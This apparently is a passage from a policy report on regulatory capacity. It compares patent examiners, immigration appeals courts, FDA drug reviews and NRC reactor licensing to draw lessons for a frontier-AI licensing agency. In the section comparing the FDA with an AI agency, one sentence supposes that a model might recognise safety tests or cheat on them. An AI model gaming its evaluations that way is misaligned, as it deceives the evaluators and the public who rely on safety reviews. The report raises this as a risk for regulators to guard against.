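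The results fit this prediction. In lean years, grant rates in fields such as computing and medical instruments rose relative to those in fields such as furniture and clothing, where applicants refile less. The office also allowed more claims per patent in the fields with many repeat filings. (Each claim defines part of what the patent protects.)

Comparing fields removes the effect of anything that influenced all of them equally, such as a recession, but not the effect of a change that mainly affected the high-refiling fields while the office was short of money. The office's finances worsened over the 1990s, when the software and internet boom could have changed the quality of computing applications. Using 37 fields makes such a coincidence less likely but does not rule it out. The comparison also measures only differences between fields, so it does not show how much a shortage raised the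 office's overall grant rate.

Internal deadlines can add to the delay. In a separate study of procrastination, Frakes and Wasserman found that examiners completed nearly half of their first reports just before a deadline. This bunching increased when examiners began working from home, which the office introduced at different times for different examiners. Less direct supervision would explain the increase, although home working changes other things too. The rushed reports mainly led to further rounds of review, so hurrying made the whole process slower.

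In 2007 the Patent Office tried to limit repeat filings, but it withdrew the rules two years later after court challenges. *Decreasing the Patent Office's Incentives to Grant Invalid Patents* (2017), a policy paper by Frakes and Wasserman, revives the idea of a limit. It also recommends giving examiners more time and changing the fee system so that the office depends less on granting patents for revenue.

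### What more examiner time would cost

If an agency has a fixed budget, giving each application more time means deciding fewer of them. In a simplified form of the constraint in the 2017 study:

applications decided = budget / (hours per application × cost per hour)

Suppose an AI agency that can finish 30 reviews a year doubles the time it spends on each one. It can then finish only 15. If 24 applications still arrive each year, the backlog grows by nine annually. Without more money, the agency would make better decisions, but many of them would be late.

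The legal scholar Mark Lemley argued in 2001 that the patent office is right not to examine applications more thoroughly. Few patents ever matter commercially, so he thought it cheaper to let courts examine the few that people dispute. Wasserman and Frakes challenge this view in *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (2019). According to Jotwell, they estimate that more thorough examination would cost $660 million a year, which applicants would pay through fees, and would save over $900 million a year in litigation and in the cost of obtaining patents.

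The savings do not include the benefit to consumers of fewer undeserved monopolies, so the full gain could be larger. But the estimate relies on the earlier finding that hurried examiners grant too many patents, and the effect of extra time is uncertain. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out 'Bad Patents'* (2019) reports that doubling examination time would lower the grant rate by 19 percentage points. The 2017 study gave a range of 9 to 24 points, or about 40,000 to 100,000 fewer patents a year. The patent office would also need many new examiners. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office had already reported that the patent office's hiring was not enough to reduce the backlog.

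Lemley's argument applies poorly to frontier AI. A licensing agency might review only a few dozen models a year, and most of them would matter commercially. Courts can cancel a bad patent years later, but they cannot recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them.

### Appeals judges and the surge in immigration cases

In February 2002 Attorney General John Ashcroft promised to clear a backlog of about 56,000 cases at the Justice Department's Board of Immigration Appeals. The board began normally assigning each case to one member instead of three, and gave no reasons in more than half of its decisions. Its output doubled almost immediately. More immigrants then appealed to the federal courts, which created a large amount of work for judges there.

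Most of the new cases went to the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, and the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states. Their caseloads rose by more than 40%, while those of the other regional appeals courts rose much less.

*Lightened Scrutiny* (Huang, 2011) examined civil appeals unrelated to the surge, such as disputes over contracts, copyright and employment. Between 1999 and 2001, the Second Circuit overturned at least part of the lower court's decision in about 10% of civil appeals, and the Ninth Circuit in about 13%. Three years into the surge, the extra cases had lowered both rates by about four percentage points, so roughly a third of the appeals that would once have succeeded were failing. The rates stayed fairly flat in the nine comparison courts.

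Huang studied civil cases because the immigration cases had changed. If the board was making hastier decisions, judges might overturn more or fewer of them for that reason alone. Immigration appeals also went directly from the board to the appeals courts, so they did not add to the workload of the trial judges whose civil rulings Huang tracked. Civil appeals declined as gradually in the courts flooded with immigration appeals as they did elsewhere, which makes a sudden change in the type of civil case unlikely.

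An earlier vacancy crisis in the Second Circuit provides a second test. By 1998, five of the court's 13 judgeships were vacant. The court overturned fewer decisions as vacancies accumulated and more once the Senate had filled four of them. A change in the judges' politics would not explain both the fall and the rise, because the share of Democratic appointees grew when the seats emptied and again when they filled.

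The result also held when Huang excluded cases involving people without lawyers or the federal government, whose lawyers were busy with the immigration surge. Still, only two courts had the surge, so another change affecting both after 2002 could account for some of the decline. The records do not identify individual judges or show how the courts handled each case. Judges may have read less, or clerks and staff lawyers may have passed fewer problems to them.

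Huang notes that an overworked appeals court may be wise to trust the trial judge, because a hurried reversal could itself be wrong. A court that overturns fewer decisions is therefore not necessarily making more mistakes. An overloaded AI agency could similarly rely more on a developer's own tests, but this would be riskier because a developer, unlike a trial judge, has a financial interest in the outcome.

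This did not require any change to the courts' written rules on how closely to review lower courts. Huang calls the resulting differences between courts "silent splits", which the Supreme Court would have difficulty detecting. An AI agency could likewise keep its published standards while its evaluators ran fewer tests.

The study also shows that a surge in one type of case can reduce scrutiny of another. In October 2005 the Second Circuit began putting immigration appeals on a separate track, usually without oral argument. An AI agency could reserve a team for testing entirely new models, so that a rush of minor updates would not use up the time for that work, though the team would sometimes be idle.

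### What decides between delay and leniency

Overloaded reviewers tended to make whichever decision took less work. An examiner can grant a patent with almost no written justification, but a rejection needs reasons and often leads to further argument. Huang quotes Judge Ruggero Aldisert's warning that courts may uphold some decisions because overturning them requires a long, researched opinion.

For an AI evaluator, the easier decision would depend on whether developers must prove that a model is safe or the government must prove that it is dangerous. If developers could release a model unless the government showed it was dangerous, evaluators with too little time would find less evidence for blocking releases, and a larger number of dangerous models would get through. A law like the SAFE AI Act could have this effect if officials had to justify each use of their veto.

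If the developer must instead prove that its model is safe, evaluators can refuse an incomplete application or ask for more tests. They can also leave the application undecided, which may require no explanation. Such delays would be more likely under the MONITOR Act. Even under such a law, evaluators might approve a dangerous model after too short a search, because a model that has passed a few tests can look much like one that has passed many.

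How an agency measures its staff's work can also affect their standards. The patent office counts finished applications, and in 2008 it called delay and the backlog its biggest challenge. The quality of decisions is harder to measure, and a government inspector found in 2015 that the office's quality checks were largely ineffective. Appeals courts also put pressure on slow judges, who have to explain late opinions to their colleagues. If an AI agency reported only its waiting times, its managers would have a reason to shorten reviews. The agency could counter this by having a second team retest a random sample of approved models and publishing how often that team disagreed with the approval.

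Developers' ability to reapply could also encourage approvals, because each refusal could create another review, as the fixes to GPT-5.6's safeguards did, while an approval would end the work. The agency could weaken this incentive by charging the full cost of every repeat review, provided it could use the money to hire evaluators. It should avoid relying on fees that developers pay only after approval.

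The main reason to expect AI evaluators to behave differently from patent examiners is that their mistakes could be much more visible. Few people notice a bad patent on an invention that never sells. If criminals used a newly approved model to shut down hospitals, the public would quickly ask who had approved it. Officials who feared being blamed would probably delay a model with alarming test results, even if many others were waiting for review. Carpenter's model of a regulator that protects its reputation predicts the same caution.

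But some wrong approvals would be hard to notice. If several models could have helped with an attack, investigators might not know which one the criminals used. Harm might also appear after the evaluators responsible had left, especially if they had joined the government for only a year or two. Developers, by contrast, would notice a delay immediately and could complain to Congress or the White House.

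An overloaded AI agency might therefore be slow with new flagship models and lenient with routine updates. Updates would be more numerous, and approving them would seem safer because an earlier version had already passed. But a routine update could add an important new capability. Patents and civil appeals offer little evidence on how reviewers behave when a wrong approval could kill people. Drug reviewers are a closer comparison because they face that risk and also deal with companies that lose money with every month of delay.

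## What more staff and fixed deadlines did to drug reviews

In 1992 Congress gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) money to hire more drug reviewers, and the agency accepted target dates in return. Reviews became much faster. Researchers still disagree about whether the approved drugs became less safe.

### The backlog and the bargain of 1992

Until 1962 a new drug could go on sale if the FDA did not object in time, but since then manufacturers have had to wait for approval. A shortage of reviewers therefore delayed new drugs. In the early 1980s the FDA's drug centre had about 1,000 employees, and approval took about two years on average. Critics complained less about refusals than about how long the agency took over drugs it eventually approved. When Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) in 1992, regulators abroad approved 70% of new medicines before the FDA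 did, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026).

Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies pay fees that the FDA spends on reviewing their products. Olson's *How Have User Fees Affected the FDA?* reports that the listed fee for an application rose from $100,000 in 1993 to $233,000 in 1996. In return, the FDA promised to decide 90% of applications by a target date. The target was six months for "priority" drugs, which offer a significant improvement over existing treatments, and 12 months for standard drugs. In 1997 the target for standard drugs fell to ten months.

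The FDA can meet a target date without approving the drug by sending a "complete response letter", which explains why it will not approve the application in its present form. The company can then fix the problems and file again. If the FDA misses the date, the drug stays off the market while the company waits. But the agency had a strong reason to meet its targets, because missing them could cost it tens of millions of dollars in fees.

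The staff figures in the table come from *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012). The review times come from KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* and the Chamber of Commerce.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Staff of the drug centre | 1,041 in 1981 | 2,395 in 2005 |
| Average review time | 33 months in 1991 | 19 months in 2001 |
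| Approval time, according to the Chamber | Average of over 29 months in 1992 | Median of 12 months for standard drugs and 8 for priority drugs in 2026 |

The Chamber compares an average with a median. A few very slow reviews raise an average but barely affect a median, so the improvement was probably smaller than the Chamber's figures suggest.

### More staff or company money

Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) studied 843 drug applications submitted to the FDA between 1977 and 2000 and found that review times fell by 3.3 months for every 100 additional staff. The amount of funding mattered much more than whether it came from drug companies.

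The FDA had already begun hiring before 1992, which helps to separate the two explanations. According to Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA ''has no impact on approval times''* (2003), the effect of extra staff was visible several years before the fee law. If staffing had stayed at its 1980 level, the average approval time would have remained at about 24 months throughout the 1980s and 1990s. The researchers also looked for effects of the law beyond the extra staff and found nothing clear. (The 24 months is hard to reconcile with the 33 months reported for 1991. The two sources probably measure different groups of drugs, so it is safer to compare dates within one source.)

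The drug centre added 1,354 employees between 1981 and 2005. If every 100 had shortened reviews by 3.3 months, the total reduction would have been 45 months, longer than the average review, so the gain from hiring cannot have stayed at that rate. The 2012 study by Carpenter and colleagues instead estimates a proportional effect, with each extra employee raising a drug's monthly chance of approval by about 0.1%, or roughly 10% for every 100 employees. By that estimate, 100 more people would shorten a 24-month wait by about two months and a 12-month wait by about one.

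Other changes during these decades, such as AIDS activists' pressure on the FDA to approve drugs faster, may also have contributed. But the evidence that staffing mattered is fairly strong, because the improvement began before the fees did. Carpenter's model of a regulator that protects its reputation leaves out the effect of staffing, because it assumes that the regulator can study any number of products at once.

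### Approvals just before the deadline

In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved shortly before their review deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. They counted withdrawals for safety reasons and black-box warnings, the most serious warnings on American drug labels. In the original figures, 14% of these drugs had such a problem, compared with 3% of other drugs.

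The FDA objected that the data contained errors. Carpenter admitted omitting four or five black-box warnings but said the FDA's records had also missed many. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected rates as 15% of the 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5% of the 226 others.

Those percentages amount to about 13 problem drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. At a 5% rate, the first group would have had about four. The finding therefore depends on about nine extra cases, which is why a dispute over a few warnings mattered so much.

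The 2012 study by Carpenter and colleagues first examined how far into review approvals came, using 1,034 drugs with new active ingredients approved between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month target, a priority drug still under review was eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the chance had fallen almost twelvefold. There was no such peak before 1992. For standard drugs, the peak came in the twelfth month until 1997 and in the tenth month after Congress shortened the target. Because the peak moved with the deadline, the deadline almost certainly caused it.

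The study then compared the later safety records of 337 drugs. For those approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a new black-box warning were 3.3 times as high as for other drugs, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high. Both estimates are imprecise. The reported standard errors give 95% intervals of about 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals.

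Carpenter and colleagues suspect that deadlines do the most harm to the last stage of the review, when the FDA consults outside experts and settles the wording of the label, including warnings to doctors. In 2003 some FDA staff told government inspectors that deadlines left too little time for this work. The study found that drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee. The FDA might therefore have been right to approve some of these drugs but too hurried to write adequate warnings.

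The late approvals could have more problems even if reviewers had enough time, because reviewers may approve clearly safe drugs early and argue about doubtful ones until the deadline. The researchers controlled for how new each drug was and compared similar drugs from the two groups, but they could not observe all the doubts reviewers had.

In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli corrected what they called clear errors in the 2012 data, added other possible explanations, and found that the link between deadlines and safety was neither robust nor statistically significant. One reason for caution is that the FDA had an interest in the answer, and Nardinelli was the FDA economist who had criticised the 2008 study. But so few drugs had serious problems that reasonable changes to the data could make the link disappear. The evidence that deadlines bunch approvals is much stronger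 than the evidence that they make drugs less safe.

### Faster reviews and adverse reactions

*The risk we bear* (Olson, 2008) examined review length rather than closeness to a deadline. Among drugs approved between 1990 and 2001, those with faster reviews had more reports of serious adverse reactions. Olson adjusted for how widely patients used each drug, their age, sex and medical conditions, and whether the drug was new or already on sale abroad. Once Olson accounted for review speed, the user fees themselves had little connection with adverse reactions.

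That result suggests that any harm from the fee programme came from faster reviews, not from companies using their money to influence decisions. But the FDA may speed up reviews of drugs for serious diseases, where it accepts more risk because patients have few alternatives. Olson's controls reduce this problem but don't eliminate it.

A drug's history abroad also complicates the comparison. Grabowski (2008), in *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?*, considers both review time and the American "launch lag", the time between a drug's first sale abroad and its arrival in the United States. A longer lag lets American doctors learn from foreign patients' experience, and faster reviews shorten it. Researchers who hold the lag constant may therefore miss part of the harm that faster reviews cause, while those who ignore it may attribute to faster reviews harm that resulted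 from a company's decision to launch in America first.

A 2014 study by Frank and colleagues compared the years before and after 1992 and found more black-box warnings and withdrawals in the later period, when approval was faster. The consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills attributes this to more than industry funding, because many laws and attitudes changed at the same time. Other comparisons, including one by the FDA, found no change in the share of new drugs that companies later withdrew. Warnings may have become more common even if withdrawals did not, partly because doctors and regulators became better at detecting side effects.

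### The value of earlier access

Drug studies can also measure the harm to patients who wait for a useful treatment to be approved. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) estimated that faster access under the fee programme saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years, while unsafe drugs cost no more than about 56,000. The upper limit on losses assumes that the fee law caused every safety withdrawal since it began and that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody. On these figures, the benefits were at least three times the harm. A revised version of the paper was published as *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (2008).

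The calculation indicates that faster access was probably worth a great deal, but not whether reviewers made more mistakes. It combines all drug classes and covers only applications submitted by September 2002, as NBER's *The Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* points out. It also leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on the market with new warnings.

Even for withdrawn drugs, the upper limit may be too low. Critics argue that the analysis underestimated the damage from drugs such as Vioxx, a painkiller that caused heart attacks, because it used unsuitable data. In their 2012 study, Carpenter and colleagues associate each safety withdrawal with almost 30,000 additional reports of deaths, though they warn that such reports do not prove that a drug was responsible. If only a fifth of those deaths were due to the drug and each shortened a life by ten years, one withdrawal would account for about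 59,000 lost life-years, more than the supposed limit for all withdrawn drugs combined.

The studies' findings are therefore more compatible than they seem. Deadlines could have led the FDA to approve a few additional dangerous drugs while saving more lives through earlier treatment. The size of the harm remains unsettled because serious safety problems are rare and researchers cannot randomly assign drugs to fast or slow reviews.

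### Staff losses since 2025

Thousands of people left the FDA in 2025, including through layoffs and early retirement. The drug centre still met its target dates for 44 of the 46 novel drugs it approved that year, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA Novel Drug Approvals 2026*. *It's About Time* (Silverman and Pham, 2026) also found that the agency met nearly all its targets for novel products. The agency approved 56 novel treatments in total, down from 59 in 2024, according to BioSpace's *Deep dive*.

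These figures make the FDA's record look better than it was because they cover only approved drugs, leaving out any application that was overdue and still undecided at the end of the year. *FDA drug delays rise in Q3*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reported the investment bank RBC's count of all decisions due in the third quarter of 2025. The FDA approved 73% of the drugs, refused 15% and missed the date for 11%, compared with its usual 4%.

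According to RBC, cited in BioSpace's *6 FDA Decisions To Watch in Q1 2026*, the FDA met only about 75% of its deadlines in the second half of 2025. That figure is close to the share of drugs approved in the third quarter, so it may count refusals as missed deadlines. Some decisions due in late 2025 were still pending in January 2026.

The cuts therefore seem to have caused some delay but no general breakdown. A standard review takes ten months, so reviewers had probably done much of the work on drugs approved in 2025 before their colleagues left. Managers may also have put work with target dates ahead of other duties. In November 2026 the FDA still had more than 1,000 open jobs, and drug companies were finding it harder to deal with the agency (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*).

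Monitoring after approval was already weak. The fee programme's early growth went mainly into faster reviews, much less into detecting the risks of drugs already on sale. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The FDA requires follow-up studies for drugs and devices*, found that hundreds of required studies of approved products were behind schedule. Companies carry out those studies, so the 2025 cuts may not have caused the delays, but an agency needs staff to make companies finish the work.

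The FDA has also lacked stable leadership. In December 2026 it again came under an acting commissioner, Sara Brenner, and some analysts expect it to have no permanent head for the rest of President Trump's term (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*). A month earlier, the agency had quietly shelved a pilot programme for especially fast reviews, according to Liu (2026, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*).

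### Renewing the fees in 2027

Every five years, Congress has to renew the FDA's power to collect fees. The current law expires on 30 September 2027, and the proposed renewal would cover fiscal years 2028 to 2032 (Akin's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*). The new agreement is the first in 30 years to cost less and include less hiring than its predecessor, according to Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*. An FDA official expects Congress to approve the renewal despite the change of party control in the November elections (RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*).

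The renewal also addresses delays that hiring more reviewers would not fix. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, says problems at drug factories are a leading cause of refusals, even when the evidence from patients is strong. Under the renewal, the FDA would hold an extra meeting with a company three to six months before it applies, and another after inspecting its factory. The Chamber supports these changes and warns that a lapse in the fees could lengthen reviews.

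### How the FDA differs from a frontier AI agency

Extra staff may speed up AI reviews less than they sped up drug reviews. Drug companies run the clinical trials, and FDA reviewers check the submitted results using fairly stable methods. AI evaluators do much of their own testing, and their tests keep changing. They might use extra staff to look for more dangers instead of finishing sooner. An AI agency that relied on developers' results could work more like the FDA, but it would need ways to check that a model had not recognised the tests or cheated on them.

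An AI regulator would save some time by having few applicants. *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues, 2004) studied 766 new drugs and found that large companies got faster approvals partly because the FDA knew them from earlier applications, as Carpenter's model predicts. Evaluators would soon know the few leading AI developers well.

AI approvals would probably also bunch up before deadlines, because the bunching comes from the penalty for lateness rather than anything specific to medicine. Patent examiners also finish many reports just before their deadlines. If an AI agency had 60 days to decide, the last week might be the busiest, and the developer's final safeguard fixes might arrive then too. The agency could leave time to review them by requiring all fixes two weeks before the decision, or by restarting the clock after a major change.

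An AI agency would also find it harder to learn whether its deadlines were too short. The corrected 2008 study covered 314 drugs. At 17 applications a year, an agency would need more than 18 years to collect as many cases, and by then it could learn little about current models from its early reviews. Doctors report suspected drug reactions to the FDA, but an AI agency would have to create a similar system for tracing harm to particular models. It would get an answer sooner by repeating a sample of its reviews with more time.

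### Fees from a handful of AI developers

User fees could solve much of an AI agency's funding problem. Fifty evaluators would cost $23 million a year. If five developers split that equally, each would pay $4.6 million, less than 0.1% of the $5 billion in revenue that makes a developer "very large" under the July FRONTIER Act. Fees would not remove federal pay limits or shorten the wait for security clearances.

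The FDA sets its fees based on the money it needs and the number of applications it expects, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. That method would be risky with few applicants. If an AI agency expected 17 applications, it would charge about $1.35 million for each. If developers then filed only 12, perhaps by bundling several models into one application, the agency would collect $6.8 million less than planned, enough to pay 15 of its 50 evaluators. The evaluators would have less work that year, but the agency would need them again when applications recovered.

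An equal annual charge on each large developer would be steadier and would not reward bundling. But if one of the five closed, merged with another or fell below the law's threshold, the agency would lose the money for ten evaluators. A reserve equal to one year's fees would give it time to adjust. Congress would also need to keep paying its own share. U.S. law does not allow drug fees to replace the FDA's ordinary funding, and an AI law without such a rule might leave the agency with no more money than before.

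Fees can also make an agency dependent on the companies it regulates. Drug companies paid for about half of the FDA's spending on new drug reviews in 2008 and more than 60% later. They also help negotiate the targets set each time the fees are renewed. Olson's results and the 2003 staffing study give little sign that company money by itself changed the FDA's decisions. But the drug industry is large, and no single company provided most of the money. Five AI developers could coordinate more easily, and if they threatened to oppose a renewal, every evaluator's job would be at risk.

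Congress could reduce that influence by making the charge permanent and collecting it whatever the agency decides about a model. It could also fund the agency through fees without tying the money to review deadlines, so that no evaluator would have to approve a model by a particular day to protect the agency's budget. Before 1992, the FDA had gained staff but had neither fees nor target dates, and its reviews were already getting faster. Developers would probably resist paying without a promise of speed. The agency could instead promise them a set number of trained evaluators and report its progress publicly, as the FDA does in its *PDUFA and BsUFA Quarterly Hiring Updates*. If it also published its waiting times, developers could see whether the extra staff were shortening reviews.

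## Nuclear licensing and the stall in US reactor construction

US reactor building nearly halted after the 1970s, mainly because growth in electricity demand slowed and construction costs soared, which led utilities to stop placing orders. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, often gets the blame, and the record partly supports this. Safety rules that changed during construction made plants slower and more expensive to build, but a shortage of reviewers contributed little to the halt.

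### The boom and the cancellations

In the 1960s the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. A utility needed a construction permit to start building a plant and a separate operating licence to run it. Many utilities started building before the design was complete, so the regulator could still demand changes to a half-built plant.

A court ruling in July 1971 caused the clearest licensing delay of the period. Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland persuaded a federal appeals court that the commission had to weigh each plant's environmental effects itself. The commission issued almost no new licences for about 18 months while it rewrote its procedures. Despite the delay, utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, more than in any other year.

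Growth in electricity demand then slowed, from about 7% a year before the 1973 oil crisis to around 3% after it. At the old rate demand would have doubled in ten years, but at the new rate it would grow by only a third. This left utilities with far more plants on order than they needed, and rising interest rates made those plants harder to finance. By the end of 1978 they had cancelled dozens of reactors, and they ordered only two that year.

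New reactor orders had almost ended before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, and utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. After the accident, the NRC, which had taken over regulation in 1975, stopped issuing operating licences for most of a year and then required changes to control rooms, operator training and emergency plans. The Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* says that delays increased dramatically after the accident and that the United States stopped building plants as a result. But the accident better explains why many plants already under construction took a decade or more to finish, or never opened, than why utilities stopped ordering new ones.

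### Construction costs and changing rules

*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) covers 349 reactors in seven countries. It reports "overnight" costs, which exclude interest, as if each plant were built in one night. American reactors begun in the late 1960s cost about $600 to $900 per kilowatt of capacity in 2010 dollars. Those begun a few years later and finished before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 cost $1,800 to $2,500, so costs had roughly tripled before the accident. Some plants that were unfinished in 1979 eventually cost more than $10,000 per kilowatt.

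Costs rose much less in several other countries, and in South Korea they fell. The three researchers conclude that nuclear power does not inevitably become more expensive. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, object that overnight costs don't show the full expense of slow construction. If a utility borrows at 12% and spreads its spending evenly, interest adds 27% to the cost of a plant built in five years and 75% to one built in ten. The slower plant therefore costs 38% more for the same overnight cost. Koomey and colleagues also criticise the study for including early demonstration reactors and accuse it of using data selectively.

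The objection about interest is strong for comparisons of the full price of plants, but it does not undermine the finding that American costs rose steeply before 1979. Adding interest would probably make the rise steeper. Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, also found that falling costs and faster building gave way to rising costs and a stall in the late 1960s and 1970s. That pattern appears across seven countries, so the American regulator cannot be the whole explanation, though some foreign regulators copied its rules.

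*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) breaks down the cost of building American nuclear plants. According to Van Doren's review, *Nuclear Power*, utilities built 107 plants from 1967 through 1978, and the cost of a plant more than doubled each time total US nuclear capacity doubled. Later plants of the same design cost more than the first, which MIT News calls contrary to expectations, since costs usually fall as builders gain experience.

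More than half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from soft costs outside the reactor hardware, such as engineering and supervision. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled, mainly because on-site workers got less done per hour. Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute only part of that rise to safety rules.

The share of costs due to changing requirements is hard to measure. If the NRC changed a rule and workers had to tear out finished pipes, the accounts would show more engineering and lower productivity, just as they would if managers had planned the job badly. Changing requirements therefore probably cost more than a count of extra concrete and steel suggests, but the data do not show how much more.

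Licensing delays were most expensive at the end of a project. Before construction, a utility has borrowed relatively little, so waiting is fairly cheap. Once a plant has cost $5 billion, a year's wait for the operating licence adds $600 million in interest at 12%. In *Ecology Law Quarterly*, Smith argues that licensing delays contributed to enormous costs, including $6.5 billion for a single reactor at Seabrook in New Hampshire. The Shoreham plant in New York cost $5.5 billion and never operated. State and county officials had refused to take part in its emergency planning, and more reviewers could not have settled that dispute.

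### How the NRC earns its budget

The NRC recovers most of its costs from the companies it regulates. Its *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) gives a total budget of $971.5 million, of which fees must cover about $819 million. Applicants and licensees pay $188 million of that for specific services, mostly at an hourly rate. Annual charges bring in the other $631 million, including $5.6 million from each of 95 operating reactors.

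The NRC's standard rate is $337 an hour. About $154 covers the salaries and benefits of the staff who do the work, and the rest covers support staff, management and other overheads. When employees leave, the NRC has to spread those overheads over fewer hours, so each remaining hour costs more. In fiscal 2026 its direct staff fell by 7% and the rate rose by 6%.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) bills for reviews by the hour, but it cannot enlarge its budget by reviewing slowly. Congress sets the total, and annual charges make up whatever the hourly fees do not bring in. The NRC expected $17 million less from hourly fees in 2026 than the year before and raised its annual charges.

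The weakness of the system is that the applicant pays for reviewers' time, so they can ask another question at little cost to their agency. This is hardest on start-ups with no plants and no income. The fees also begin before a company applies. NuScale, which designs small reactors, paid $12 million for eight years of preliminary talks, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Recommendations for Enhancing the Safety Focus of New Reactor Regulatory Reviews* (2018). An AI agency that billed by the hour could similarly discourage young companies from asking for advice early, when it would save evaluators the most work.

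### The Vogtle licence

In 1989 the NRC created a new licensing process to avoid the uncertainty of the old one. A manufacturer could have a standard design certified, and a utility could then apply for a single licence to build and operate a reactor of that design. Two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia were the first to receive such a licence.

Southern applied to license its Vogtle project in March 2008, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approved the application in February 2012, just under four years later, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC issues licenses for Southern's Vogtle project*. The NRC's chairman voted against approval. By then the owners had spent about $4 billion on licensing and site work because they had been preparing the site since late 2008, according to ENR's *Measuring the Significance of A New Nuclear Powerplant License*.

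The NRC had already certified the design of Vogtle's reactor, the Westinghouse AP1000, when Westinghouse applied to amend it in 2007. Westinghouse submitted the last of several revisions in June 2011. According to the NRC's milestone list for Vogtle, the agency finished its environmental statement in April 2011 and its main hearing in September. It did not publish the amended design certificate until 30 December, and it approved the licence six weeks later. The unfinished design therefore seems to have determined the licence date more than the review of the plant itself did.

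Construction went much worse than licensing. The owners expected to open the reactors in 2016 and 2017 for $14 billion. The first entered commercial operation in July 2023 and the second in 2024, and the total cost passed $30 billion. Reuters Events' *Vogtle's troubles bring US nuclear challenge into focus* describes repeated overruns. The NRC recorded about 40,000 hours of inspection and technical support at the two reactors between 2012 and 2020. That is equivalent to three or four staff members over the period, each spending 1,481 hours a year on direct work.

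In 2007 the NRC expected 20 applications for 31 reactors within 18 months, according to GAO, the congressional watchdog. The agency eventually approved licences for 14 reactors, but utilities finished only the two at Vogtle because cheap natural gas and slow growth in demand had made the others unattractive. GAO's *Strategic Human Capital Management* (2017) reports that the NRC had hired staff for growth that did not happen and had cut its workforce since 2011.

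### The NuScale review

NuScale applied for certification of its first design at the end of 2016. The NRC accepted the application in March 2017 and finished the safety review in August 2020, roughly on its 42-month schedule. It did not turn the approval into a formal rule until January 2023.

The Nuclear Energy Institute reports that the first 14 months of review cost NuScale over $28 million. At the NRC's rate in those years, about $270 an hour, that would pay for about 104,000 hours, or 60 people working full time. The actual staff hours were probably lower, because the bill included contractors. NuScale expected to pay $55 million to $65 million by the end, while the NRC had originally forecast $40 million.

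NuScale's original design was certified but not built. Its first customer, a group of utilities in Utah and neighbouring states, abandoned its project in November 2023 after the expected price of the electricity rose sharply. NuScale had also designed a more powerful version, which the NRC approved in May 2025 after a review of about 22 months. This review took roughly half as long as the first because the technology was familiar.

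### Reviewers, depth and the quality of applications

An NRC staff report, *10 CFR Part 52 Application Reviews*, explains what delayed each design. The table combines those explanations with the Nuclear Energy Institute's cost figures, in 2017 dollars.

| Design | Safety review | Cost | What affected the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP600 | 69 months | $41 million | New safety systems that needed extra testing |
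| AP1000 | 27 months | $55 million, with the amendment | Reviewers reused their work on the AP600 |
| AP1000 amendment | 43 months | Included above | Design changes, and licence reviews at the same time |
| ESBWR | 63 months | $78 million | New guidance, changes of reviewers and late design changes |
| U.S. EPR | Suspended after 7 years | $91 million | Late or inadequate answers and repeated revisions |
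| US-APWR | Unfinished after 7 years | $95 million | Too few reviewers at first, then new methods of analysis |

The US-APWR is the only reactor design whose review was clearly delayed by a shortage of NRC staff. The NRC had not budgeted for the review and put it behind other applications. Mitsubishi, the developer, then changed how it calculated the effects of earthquakes, and later moved engineers to the restart of Japanese reactors after the Fukushima accident. More reviewers would have helped in the first years but would not have solved these later problems.

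Staffing also affected two of the other reviews. The NRC was reviewing several licence applications for AP1000 plants at the same time as the design amendment, and a reorganisation gave the ESBWR new reviewers partway through.

The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, blames the depth of review. It says that review costs more than quadrupled over two decades even though new designs were safer, and that reviewers asked for details they did not need for a decision. Its own table shows an increase of just under fourfold, from $24 million for the earlier System 80+ design to $95 million. The two most expensive reviews were the two that applicants never completed, so poor applications account for some of the growth.

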